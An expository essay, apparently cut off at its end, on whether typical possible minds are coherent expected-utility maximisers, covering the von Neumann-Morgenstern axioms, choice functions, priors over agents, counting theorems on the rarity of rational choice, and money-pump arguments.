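# Are Typical Minds Coherent? Expected Utility and Priors over Possible Agents

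## Coherence, agents and priors over possible minds

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when its choices fit one consistent set of preferences. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a simple example of incoherence in its reference page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). A shopper prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices, because whichever fruit is ranked first, the shopper prefers one of the others. Economists add that such a shopper is open to a money pump, in which he pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up with the fruit he started with.

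Such a plain cycle is probably unusual among human shoppers, but the question here is how common agents like this are among possible minds in general, including animals, machines and programs that nobody has written. Economists and game theorists commonly assume that agents maximise expected utility, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* before asking why anyone should expect it. Other people suspect that almost every possible mind resembles the fruit shopper. This disagreement is partly about what coherence requires and partly about how to spread probability over the possible minds.

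### Preferences and expected utility

A preference relation records how an agent compares pairs of options. L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M. If M ≽ L also holds, the agent is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers L. The options can be lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as an apple with probability 0.3 and a quince with probability 0.7. A guaranteed pear is also a lottery, in which the pear has probability 1.

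Decision theorists usually ask four things of such a relation.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Indifference is easy to confuse with having no preference at all, and a small bonus tells them apart. Someone exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one comes with an extra dollar. Someone who simply cannot compare them may still be unable to choose after the dollar appears, and that person violates completeness.
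- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The fruit shopper violates it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Say an agent prefers a certain pear to an even chance of an apple or a quince. Now a coin toss comes first, and tails means no fruit in either case. The agent should still prefer the pear side of the bargain. An agent that values certainty for its own sake might switch, because the pear is no longer certain.
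- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. This excludes outcomes so good or so bad that no probability, however small, can offset them.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that these conditions together are enough for a utility function. In the form that Levine gives, for a finite set of outcomes ω: if a preference relation on lotteries satisfies all four, then there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that

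L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Each sum is an expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. An agent that breaks any of the four conditions has no representation of this kind.

The fruits show where utility numbers come from. Suppose a different shopper ranks apple over pear over quince, and set u(apple) = 1 and u(quince) = 0. By continuity, the shopper is indifferent between getting a pear for certain and some lottery between an apple and a quince. If that lottery gives an apple with probability 0.6, then u(pear) = 0.6. Now consider an even chance of an apple or a pear. By independence, we can replace the pear with its equivalent lottery, which leaves an apple with probability 0.8 and a quince with probability 0.2. The expected utility is 0.8, so the shopper prefers this to an apple with probability 0.7 and a quince otherwise. The choice of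 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Any function au + b with a > 0 represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

The theorem doesn't show how many agents meet its conditions. It also depends on what counts as an outcome. If "an apple received in exchange for a quince" and "an apple kept when a pear was on offer" are different outcomes, the first shopper's cycle disappears, because he never faces the same apple twice. AI Impacts, following the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, makes the more general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since some utility function rates that history above every other. Calling an agent incoherent is therefore meaningful only once someone has specified the outcomes, and much of the argument about typical minds depends on how they are specified.

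### Menus, policies and rewards

Preferences cannot be observed directly, and much of the mathematics starts from behaviour instead. A choice function is a rule that assigns a chosen item to every menu of options. The first shopper's choice function gives the apple from {apple, pear}, the pear from {pear, quince} and the quince from {apple, quince}. It must also give an item from the menu of all three, say the apple, even though he would choose the quince if offered only those two fruits. The definition of a choice function does not require the choices to be consistent with one another. A choice function also contains less information than a preference relation. Because it always gives an item, it does not distinguish an agent who is indifferent between two options from one who cannot compare them.

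The usual setting for agents that act over time is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.) For example, a cleaning robot might have two states, charged and flat, and two actions, clean and dock. Cleaning on a charged battery leaves it charged with probability 0.8 and flat with probability 0.2. Cleaning on a flat battery achieves nothing, and docking always leaves the battery charged.

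A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. "Clean when charged, dock when flat" is one of the four policies available to this robot if it does not randomise. Levine uses a more general version, in which the agent cannot see the state and chooses, possibly at random, based on everything it has observed and done so far. A robot without a battery gauge, for example, could not see whether it was charged.

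A reward function assigns a number to each state or transition, and a policy may maximise the total over time. Suppose the robot receives 1 for each step of cleaning on a charged battery and 0 otherwise, with later rewards counting slightly less so that the total stays finite. Then "clean when charged, dock when flat" is the best policy, and "always dock" receives nothing. If the reward function rewards docking instead, "always dock" is best. A policy is therefore coherent if it maximises some reward function from a stated class. The class has to exclude trivial reward functions, because every policy maximises a reward that is zero everywhere.

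### Behaving as if, and having a goal inside

An agent whose preferences satisfy the four conditions behaves, in Levine's words, "as if" it were maximising expected utility, but this implies nothing about the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Two cleaning robots both clean when charged and dock when flat. One follows a two-line table of these rules. The other stores a description of a clean floor and a map of how its actions change the world, and uses them to work out each step. No one could tell the robots apart by watching them in their home setting. But if both are moved to a building where the dock is dead and a charging mat lies by the door, and both are given the new map, the robot with the table will keep docking while the planner will use the mat. Here, an agent contains a represented goal when something inside it stands for an outcome and the agent selects its actions by reference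 to that thing, so that altering it would redirect the agent's behaviour towards a different outcome.

Levine makes a similar point with a thermostat. If you connect it to a cooling unit instead of a heater, the room keeps getting colder, because each drop in temperature triggers more cooling. The thermostat moves the room toward its set temperature only as long as the mechanisms around it stay the same.

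Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem, which Levine presents, about agents that choose nearly as well as possible across a wide family of changes to their environment. An observer who knows such an agent's utility can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the relevant part of that environment from the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Levine cautions that the theorem does not establish how the agent represents that model, or whether it represents it at all. When the utility is unknown, behaviour alone cannot determine both the agent's goal and its beliefs. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may expect rain and dislike getting wet, or he may expect sun and like the shade.

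An agent can also have an explicit goal without behaving coherently. A chess program that explicitly aims for checkmate can, with too little time to search, choose moves that no consistent evaluation of positions would produce. Levine points out that an agent trained on a reward function often fails to adopt it as its effective utility, especially when conditions change after training.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is well explained as the pursuit of some goal. AI Impacts distinguishes it from coherence, citing Shah's example of an agent that only twitches on the ground. The agent is perfectly coherent under a utility function that ranks that exact series of twitches highest, but hardly anyone would say it was pursuing a goal.

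### The space of possible minds

The idea of surveying all possible minds goes back at least to the early 1980s. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist, published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He proposed classifying what different systems can do and then explaining the mechanisms that enable them to do it, and he expected the space to have many discontinuities and extremes. Doyle (1991), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, a revision of a 1982 report, approached possible minds from the philosophy of mind and defined them by the psychological theories they realise. Neither Sloman nor Doyle set out to estimate what proportion of possible minds are of each kind. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space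 of Possible Minds*, later used Sloman's phrase to cover the minds that arose on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, those that evolution could have produced but never did, and every artificial mind that people might build.

Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) provided the picture that most shaped the later debate. It shows all humans as a tiny dot, surrounded by the minds that humans might become and, beyond those, a vast remainder of minds in general. Yudkowsky wanted to discourage sweeping claims about what "AIs" will do. He argued that if we consider only the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. This is a good argument against claims that all minds or no minds have a property, but not against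 claims that most do, because a property can have an enormous number of exceptions and still hold for nearly every member of a larger set.

The post *Most Minds are Irrational* directly addresses what share of possible minds are rational. Its author starts from the intuition that the share is vanishingly small, reports having found no good formal statement of this, and offers the post as a step towards one, closely related to work by the agent theorist Vanessa Kosoy. The post includes counts for some toy cases, but its author's doubts about them may be more useful, because the results depend on which preferences the setup allows. If agents can have any combination of pairwise preferences, most have cycles once there are enough items, but if they can only have rankings, none do, by definition.

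### What "most minds" can mean

"Most" has no meaning for an infinite set of agents until someone chooses a measure, a rule that gives each set of agents a weight. For example, half of the positive whole numbers seem to be even when they are listed in the usual order, because every second one is even. If the same numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, only a third seem to be even.

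Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, shows that there are infinitely many possible minds by starting with a mind that has a favourite number and repeatedly making copies, each with a favourite number one higher than the last. This works whether the first mind is coherent or incoherent, so there are infinitely many minds of both kinds, and counting them can't show whether typical minds are coherent.

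When the weights add up to one, the measure is a probability distribution. A prior over agents is a probability distribution held before observing the agent in question. "Most minds are incoherent" then means that the incoherent ones have a combined weight above one half. *Most Minds are Irrational* first considers a metric, which gives the distance between two agents, as a formal basis, but Kosoy pointed out to its author that the question of proportions needs only a measure.

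The choice of prior affects prediction. Suppose a stranger picks an apple over a pear and a pear over a quince, and is then offered an apple and a quince. If the prior admits only rankings, she will certainly take the apple. If it treats each pairwise choice as a separate toss of a fair coin, her first two choices don't help predict the third, and the chance that she takes the apple is one half.

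That coin-tossing prior is a measure over behaviours. It gives equal weight to everything an agent could do in some setting, for example one eighth to each of the eight patterns of strict preference among three fruits, or one quarter to each of the robot's four policies. This allows exact counts, but it ignores how anything would come to behave in a given way, and *Most Minds are Irrational* concedes that people do not choose their preferences between items at random. The count also depends heavily on the list of actions. In the post's chess example, an agent may try to move any piece to any square, and an illegal move forfeits the game. This choice of actions fills the space with losing players without any assumption about how minds work.

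A measure over programs assigns weight to the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Yampolskiy treats minds as the programs that would show intelligence if suitably embodied. Every program is a string of binary digits, so these minds can be arranged in an infinite list. They cannot all have equal probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite instead of one. A common choice is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to agents or goals with shorter descriptions. For instance, it can give a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, in a coding where no program is the beginning of another, so that the sum stays finite. Ten extra bits then cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A behaviour's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it.

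This measure has its own arbitrary parts. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. There is also no general procedure for deciding which programs are minds. Yampolskiy avoids this last problem by putting a time limit on the test, which is workable but adds another arbitrary choice.

A prior over agents can also come from a process that produces them, such as natural selection in a fixed environment or a training procedure that starts from random settings. Each agent's weight is the probability that the process produces it. Researchers can estimate this prior by running the process many times and recording how often the resulting agent makes cyclic choices. But each process defines its own prior, and an estimate for one may be a poor guide to another, particularly to a training method that does not exist yet.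 *Most Minds are Irrational* includes among its closing open questions how the agents that a given process can train relate to agents in general. For forecasting the conduct of real agents, that question matters more than the proportions in the full space, because nobody obtains an agent by drawing a program or a behaviour at random. Counts over behaviours and weights over programs are relevant to such a forecast only to the extent that they resemble the distribution of agents that evolution or training produces.

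## Counting proofs: how rare coherence is when choices are drawn at random

Under a prior that gives every pattern of behaviour equal weight, the share of coherent agents is the fraction of patterns that meet a given coherence requirement. For most requirements, this share falls towards zero as the setting grows. For one common requirement it is exactly one, and a small change in a requirement's wording can move the share almost all the way between zero and one.

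### Preferences between pairs

Transitivity gives the easiest count. Among k items there are k(k−1)/2 pairs. If an agent has a strict preference in every pair, and each preference can go either way, there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) possible patterns. The transitive ones are exactly the rankings of the items, of which there are k!, so the transitive share is

k! / 2^(k(k−1)/2).

With three fruits, 6 of the 8 possible patterns are coherent, or 75%. The other two are the fruit shopper's cycle and its reverse. The coherent share falls to 37.5% for four items, 11.7% for five, 2.2% for six and about 1 in 10 million for ten.

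The share of transitive agents falls this fast because each new item must be ranked consistently with all the earlier ones. An agent that already ranks nine items can compare a tenth with them in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Only ten of these give the tenth item a definite place in the ranking, either above everything, below everything, or in one of the eight gaps. So just under 2% of the agents that were transitive over nine items are still transitive over ten.

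Dropping completeness makes transitivity even rarer. If an agent may also have no preference between two items, each pair has three possible states instead of two. Transitive patterns then make up 19 of 27 for three items (70%), 219 of 729 for four (30%) and 4,231 of 59,049 for five (7%), all lower shares than before. An agent that often has no preference has fewer preferences that could clash, but if it prefers A to B and B to C, two possible states for A and C now violate transitivity instead of one.

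### Choices from menus

A choice function also selects an item from each larger menu, which leaves more room for inconsistency. A menu of j items allows j choices, so the number of choice functions is the product of all the menu sizes. Three items make three menus of two and one menu of three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Six of these fit a ranking, one for each possible ranking of the three items, because they always select the highest-ranked item on the menu. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, calculate the share of choice functions that fit a ranking: 25% for three items, 0.12% for four (24 of 20,736), about 4 in 10 billion for five, and 6 in 10²⁶ for six.

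Economists call a choice function rationalisable when it fits a ranking in this way. That happens exactly when the agent's pick from any menu is also its pick from every smaller menu that contains that item. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, recall a diner who breaks this rule. He orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. He may have a good reason, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook steak well.

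Examples like this led economists to propose looser models, in which the agent is boundedly rational. In one, the agent draws up a shortlist by one criterion and then chooses from it by another. In a second, the agent overlooks some items and chooses the best of the rest. Even models this permissive do not cover most random choosers.

### Properties that smaller sets inherit

Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson prove that the share of choice functions with a given hereditary property tends to zero as the number of items grows, provided the property holds for at least one choice function, fails for at least one, and does not depend on what the items are called. A property is hereditary if, whenever it holds for an agent's choices among some set of items, it also holds for the agent's choices among any subset of that set. Being rationalisable is hereditary, because a ranking of ten fruits contains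 a ranking of any four of them.

To prove this, start with a choice function that lacks the property, and let m be the number of items it is defined on. Let z be the share of choice functions on m items that have the property, so z is less than 1. Now divide a much larger set of items into p blocks of m items each, with no item in two blocks. No menu lies inside more than one block, so if we draw a choice function on the large set at random, the choices within each block are an independent random draw from the choice functions on m items. The whole choice function can have the property only if every block has it, and the probability of that is z^p, which goes to zero as the number of blocks grows.

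For rationalisable choice we can use blocks of three items, where z = 1/4. Thirty items make ten blocks, so the share is at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The true share is far smaller, because this bound ignores every menu that mixes items from different blocks.

Giarlotta and colleagues tighten the bound by letting blocks share an item. Two blocks that share only one item have no menu of two or more items in common, so the argument still holds. Sixteen items then yield at least twenty blocks of four, compared with four if the blocks must be separate. There are 864 choice functions on four items, counting those that differ only in the items' names as one (20,736 divided by the 24 ways of renaming the items). If q of these have the property, the share on sixteen items is at most (q/864)²⁰.

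| Model | Choice functions on 4 items that fit, of 864 | Share | Upper bound on the share for 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ranking | 1 | 0.12% | 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Status quo bias | 6 | 0.7% | 10⁻⁴³ |
| Shortlist, then choose | 11 | 1.3% | 10⁻³⁷ |
| Categorise, then choose | 304 | 35% | 10⁻⁹ |
| Limited attention | 324 | 37.5% | 10⁻⁸ |

More than a third of random choosers fit the limited-attention model when there are four items, but fewer than one in 100 million do when there are sixteen.

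The theorem covers thirteen published models of rational and boundedly rational choice, several of which allow exactly the same choice functions. It covers them because any of these models that explains an agent's choices from a set of items also explains its choices from any smaller set of those items. If two criteria account for every choice among sixteen dresses, the same two criteria account for the choices among any four of them. The status quo model needs a little more care, because the smaller set may not contain the agent's status quo option. In that case the agent follows its ranking, and we can name some other item as the status quo without changing any choice.

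The theorem also applies to hereditary properties that have nothing to do with good sense. For example, always taking the second-best item on the menu is a hereditary rule, so almost no random chooser follows it. A random choice function on many items has almost no regularity of any kind that would also hold in its parts, and the rarity of coherence is one case of this. The theorem is therefore not evidence that typical agents are systematically foolish.

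Giarlotta and colleagues conclude that, because so few choice functions fit these models, an agent whose choices do fit one is unlikely to fit it by accident. They also note that sixteen items make more than 65,000 menus, and nobody will observe an agent choosing from all of them, so the shares would have to be recalculated for the menus an experimenter actually offers.

### How many rankings a random chooser needs

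A choice function that fits no single ranking may still fit two or three, if the agent switches between them from menu to menu. Kalai and colleagues measure how far an agent is from ordinary rationality by the smallest number of rankings needed for the agent's choice on every menu to be the top available item in at least one of them.

Two rankings are enough to account for the choices of the fruit shopper who picks the apple from all three fruits. The ranking apple, pear, quince accounts for his choice of the apple from the full menu, the apple over the pear, and the pear over the quince. The ranking quince, pear, apple accounts for his choice of the quince over the apple.

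With N items, N − 1 rankings are always enough to account for the agent's choices. Let b be an item that the agent does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other items gets one ranking, with that item first and b second. If the agent chooses an item other than b, the ranking headed by that item accounts for the choice. If it chooses b, some item x must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by x places b above everything else on the menu.

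Kalai and colleagues then prove that almost every choice function needs all N − 1 rankings. Suppose fewer were enough. We can adjust the rankings so that no two have the same top item, which leaves at least two items, a and b, that never come top. Let T be the set of top items in the rankings that place a above b. T contains at most half of the other N − 2 items (if it contains more, swap a and b). The agent can never choose a from any menu that includes a, b and everything in T, because every ranking places either b or an item from T above a. There are at least 2^((N−2)/2) such menus, and a random chooser would have to avoid a on every one of them.

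With twenty items, there are at least 512 such menus, and a random chooser picks a from each with a probability of at least one in twenty. Even allowing for every possible a, b and T, fewer than 1 in 600 choice functions on twenty items can be explained by 18 or fewer rankings, so by this measure a random chooser is usually as far from having a single ranking as any agent can be.

However, the measure gives some odd results. An agent that always takes the second-best of N items needs only log₂N rankings, rounded up, or ten for 1,024 items. A voter who always picks the median of N candidates on a left-right scale needs more than N − 6√N, which is over 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates. This is nearly as many as a random chooser needs, although the voter's rule fits in one line. Needing many rankings is therefore poor evidence that an agent is disorderly. In *Rationalization of indecisive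 choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022) also object that the measure hardly distinguishes between choice functions when there are many items, since nearly all of them need the maximum number of rankings. They also note that the same two rankings can account for quite different choice functions.

### Expected utility

Even an agent with a complete ranking may be far from maximising expected utility. When the options are lotteries, the independence axiom means that how an agent ranks some pairs constrains how it can rank others, and most rankings violate these constraints. In 1967, Thomas Cover counted the orderings of points that a linear function can produce. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so his result applies directly.

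A lottery over three outcomes, an apple, a pear and a quince, is a point in a plane, because the probabilities of the apple and the pear determine the third. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks lotteries by how far they lie along some direction in this plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, the ranking changes only when the direction is at right angles to the line through two lotteries. Those two then swap places, so each pair swaps twice in a full turn.

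Ten lotteries make 45 pairs, and each pair swaps twice, so there are 90 swaps and 90 rankings between them. For N lotteries, the number is N(N−1). This assumes that the lotteries are in general position, meaning here that no three lie on one line and no two of the lines joining them are parallel. Ten lotteries can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, so only 1 ranking in 40,320 has an expected-utility representation. If each pairwise preference is instead drawn at random, so that transitivity can also fail, the share is about 1 in 400 billion.

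This count depends heavily on the number of outcomes. For ten lotteries in general position over four outcomes, Cover's formula gives 1,742 rankings with an expected-utility representation. With ten outcomes instead of four, all 3,628,800 rankings have one, because the utility function has enough free parameters to fit any ranking. Describing the outcomes more finely can therefore turn an agent that almost certainly violates independence into one whose ranking of those ten lotteries cannot reveal a violation.

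### Policies and what they could be maximising

Describing outcomes finely enough can make the coherence requirement on policies trivial. For any policy that does not randomise, we can define a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent takes the action the policy prescribes in its current state, and 0 otherwise. The policy earns the maximum at every step and any deviation earns less, so it is the unique best policy for this reward. Every such policy therefore maximises some reward on transitions, where a transition includes the action as well as the states before and after. The definition of coherence for policies excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, but this does not change the result.

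Shah made this argument well known in AI safety, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates it with the twitching agent described earlier. This kind of reward function has to be written by copying the agent's whole policy, state by state, so nobody could use it to predict what the agent will do in a state not yet copied. Requiring coherence therefore places no constraint on behavior when any reward function is allowed.

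The requirement rules out some policies again once we restrict what can have value. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* considers a world without chance, in which an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps and only the final state has any value. Suppose there are n states, the agent can go from any state to any other, and one step remains. If all the values are different, there is a single best state, and an optimal policy goes there from everywhere. Any of the n states might be the best one, so n policies are optimal for some set of values. Since a policy assigns one of n destinations to each of n states, there are nⁿ possible policies. With three states, 3 of 27 policies are optimal for some set of values. With ten, 10 out of 10 billion are. Adding earlier steps doesn't change this share, because the agent can still reach the best state on the last step wherever it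 has been.

The result is quite different if final states may have equal value, as long as they don't all have the same value. A policy can then be optimal if there is at least one state it never goes to, because we can give that state a value of 0 and all the others 1. The only policies that fail are those that use every state as a destination exactly once, and there are n! of these. With three states, 21 of 27 policies are coherent, and with ten states, 99.96% are. Allowing ties therefore changes the result from nearly all policies being incoherent to nearly all being coherent, in the same world and with the same measure.

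The theorem in *a simple toy coherence theorem* uses the looser requirement and applies to any number of steps and any connections between states. Suppose a policy moves to A from one state and to B from another, although both were available each time. If the policy is optimal, the final states that A and B lead to must have the same value. If chains of such equalities link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values. The post's example is a policy that always stays in its current state, although it could move to any other. For this policy to be optimal, each state must be at least as good as every other, so all must have the same value.

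The post presents this as an answer to the complaint that any system maximises something. It defines coherence relative to utility over a specified kind of thing, and says that coherence becomes a real constraint when an agent acts now for the sake of a distant result. If the agent may also receive arbitrary rewards along the way, every policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards. This is a fair defence of the concept, but the claim that a given agent cares about final states still needs justification. The setting is also narrow. The post notes that the proof fails when the agent is uncertain about its current state. Also, if an agent always starts from the same place in a world that branches like a tree, any path it takes can be explained by a desire to reach the end of that branch.

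### Chess players and halting programs

In chess, value depends only on how the game ends, and someone has already chosen the goal. In the earlier chess example, where an illegal attempt forfeits the game, the author put the number of possible first moves at about 7 × 10⁷⁵. That figure is 16⁶³, which seems to come from raising the number of pieces to the power of the number of possible destinations. The two numbers should be multiplied instead, since 16 pieces with 63 possible destinations each make 1,008 attempts. Only 20 of these are legal, so an agent that picks an attempt at random loses on its first turn about 98% of the time.

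Good play is still rare when the agents choose only among sensible moves. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical chess position offers about 30 reasonable moves and that a typical game lasts 40 moves. If each position has one best move, the chance of finding it 40 times in a row is 30⁻⁴⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁵⁹. Many positions must have several equally good moves, because a game has only three possible results. But even if ten of the 30 moves preserved the best available result every time, the chance would be only about 1 in 10¹⁹.

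Perfect play is a strict standard, and Kosoy objected that a strong but imperfect player also serves the goal of winning to some degree. The example's author agreed, but thought the typical agent would fail this looser standard too. He pointed to a program that plays random legal moves and is rated about 255 against other amateur programs, while a strong human player might be rated 2,500.

This shows that most agents are bad at winning chess games, which is only one possible goal. If we ask whether an agent is optimal for some result of the game, losing also counts, and the 98% of agents that forfeit on the first turn are all optimal for it.

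The same author's treatment of programs in general is even more permissive. Suppose a program scores 1 for giving the desired output, 0 for giving another output, and −1 for crashing or running on without an answer. If we assume that whatever a program outputs is what it desired, then every program that always finishes is rational. No algorithm can compute the share of programs that always finish, for the same reason that no algorithm can compute the probability that a random program halts. The requirement is very weak, so the difficulty is computing the share of coherent agents, not that they are rare.

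### What the choice of measure does

All of these shares depend on giving every behaviour equal weight. Agents drawn only from rankings are transitive by definition. If we draw a utility for each outcome at random and let the agent maximise its expected value, every agent satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Mathematics alone gives no reason to prefer one of these draws to another.

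Intermediate priors are easy to construct. Each agent starts with a ranking, and each of its pairwise preferences is then reversed with probability e, independently of the others. For any three items, the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e), which is 25% when e is one half, as in the coin-tossing prior, and 4.75% when e is 5%. Ten items contain 120 sets of three, so the average agent has 30 cyclic sets when e is one half and between five and six when e is 5%. Varying e can produce any share of transitive agents between the coin-tossing prior's share and 100%, and only observation of real agents could suggest a value for it.

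This is a serious objection to any claim that coherence is rare as such. But the proof about hereditary properties is still informative, because it works for many priors besides the uniform one. It requires only that choices in separate blocks of items be independent of each other, and that each block have at least some fixed positive probability of breaking the property. Under any such prior, coherence becomes vanishingly rare as the number of options grows.

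So coherent agents can be common in a world with many options only if one of the two conditions fails, and independence is the more likely one to fail. The cleaning robot that plans with a description of a clean floor uses the same description in every room, so its choices in one room help predict its choices in the next. If a robot instead looks up each action in a table, the entries are linked only if whoever filled in the table linked them. In the error model above, the choices have a common source, but it is imperfect. At an error rate of 5%, an agent with ten items has only about a 10% chance of making no reversals, and it is usually incoherent by the strict standard. Its choices are still quite predictable, because they agree with its underlying ranking on 95% of pairs.

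### How near random choosers come to coherence

A random chooser might in principle also miss strict coherence by only a choice or two. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking how demanding a test of consistent preferences is by simulating consumers who choose at random and seeing how many fail. If random choosers usually pass, a real person's passing is weak evidence that their preferences are consistent.

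Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, apply this idea to choices from menus. They simulated 10,000 random choosers, each picking one item from each of the eleven menus of two or more that can be made from four items. About 37% fitted the limited-attention model and 1.2% fitted the shortlist model, close to the exact shares of 324/864 and 11/864. For at least 97.5% of the random choosers, two or more choices would have to change before all their choices fitted a single ranking.

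An exact count also shows that a random chooser is unlikely to be nearly coherent, even with only four items. Of the 20,736 choice functions on four items, 24 fit a ranking and another 360 are one change away from fitting one, which together make 1.9%. A random chooser is therefore also unlikely to resemble a typical person, since 70% of the people who faced the same eleven menus in an experiment fitted a ranking perfectly.

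As the number of items grows, even the best-fitting ranking matches a random agent's choices less well. With 1,000 items, there are 499,500 pairs to choose between, and an agent that chooses by coin toss will agree with any given ranking on about half of them. By a standard bound on coin tosses, the probability that it agrees on 58% or more is below e⁻⁶³⁹³. Summing this bound over all 1,000! rankings (about e⁵⁹¹²) shows that the chance of any ranking reaching 58% is below e⁻⁴⁸⁰. The best possible ranking therefore predicts such an agent's choices only slightly better than a coin does. Under the uniform prior, then, the typical agent is not even nearly coherent, so a more tolerant definition of coherence would not include it.

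The results differ when an observer sees only some of the menus, as Giarlotta and colleagues warned. Akgün and Gerasimou ran a second simulation with five items, using 16 of the 26 menus of two or more and leaving out all the menus of three. At least 97.5% of random choosers still needed three or more changes to fit a single ranking. But the limited-attention model fitted all 10,000 random choosers, because the missing menus allowed whatever assumptions about the agent's attention were needed to make it fit. A perfect fit to that model in that experiment is therefore no evidence of coherence.

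## Exploitation theorems: which agents avoid sure losses

Under the coin-tossing prior, only about 1 agent in 10 million has transitive preferences over ten items. The best-known argument for coherence works as a filter on any prior over agents. We remove every agent that pursues a dominated strategy and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. If this removed every agent with cyclic preferences, all the agents left would be transitive, however rare they were under the original prior. We can therefore conclude little from a count of possible agents until we know which of them pursue dominated strategies, and whether they ever meet the trades that would make them do so.

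### The coherence argument

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version in 2007 and 2008. He claimed that a system's preferences always fit a utility function unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit. Yudkowsky developed the argument and held that a whole family of theorems supports it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set it out in two premises and a conclusion:

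1. Theorems show that any agent without an expected-utility representation is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

Premise 1 is about which agents the filter removes, and premise 2 is about whether advanced agents will have passed through it. Thornley argues against premise 1. Bales (2023) criticises both premises in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*. He adds that the conclusion would be uninformative unless we knew something about the agent's utilities, since every policy maximises some reward.

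### Money pumps and Dutch books

The argument works best against cyclic preferences. The fruit shopper prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and would pay a penny for each swap he likes. He starts with an apple. A trader offers him a quince for the apple and a penny, then a pear for the quince and a penny, then an apple for the pear and a penny. He accepts all three offers and ends up with an apple again, three pennies poorer, so a hundred rounds cost him $3.

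This only works on a shopper who considers one swap at a time. Suppose he knows that exactly these three offers are coming, and reasons backwards from the last. If he held a pear, he would pay to swap it for the apple. Accepting the pear would therefore leave him with an apple, and he would rather keep the quince, so he will turn the pear down. He therefore accepts only the first offer, paying a penny to swap his apple for a quince, which he prefers.

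But foresight doesn't protect him from every sequence of offers. Suppose he can first buy an apple for a penny or pass. If he passes, he can take a free pear or pass again. If he passes twice, he chooses between a free apple and a free quince. He would take the quince at the last step, so his choice at the second step is between a pear and a quince, and he would take the pear. His choice at the first step is therefore between an apple for a penny and a free pear, and he buys the apple, though he could have had it for free by passing twice and choosing it at the end. This money pump is forcing, because a strict preference determines each of his choices. He could escape only by acting against his preferences at some step, for example by committing to take the apple at the end, when he would prefer the quince.

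A similar sequence makes an agent that violates independence lose money. The agent in the earlier example prefers a certain pear to an even chance of an apple or a quince, but switches to the gamble when a coin toss comes first and tails means no fruit. Suppose it holds the gamble and knows that after heads it can exchange the gamble for a pear. It would make that exchange after heads, but before the toss it prefers to keep the gamble, so it will pay a penny to have the offer withdrawn. It could have kept the gamble for free by declining the pear.

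Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump that inflicts a sure loss on agents that violate continuity. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but will not give up B for a gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.01% or less. The agent gets a lower risk of C in return, so it does not suffer a sure loss, even though the bargain looks bad. Bales's example is an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. He sees no easy way for an adversary to exploit it, because the system would have to consider whether the adversary was lying and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

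A Dutch book is like a money pump, but it exploits an agent's beliefs instead of its preferences. Suppose an agent is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Such a loss is possible only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the rules of probability. But the fruit shopper's beliefs could obey those rules and the shopper could still trade in circles.

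### What the theorems establish

Thornley's objection is that none of the results usually cited for premise 1 implies it.

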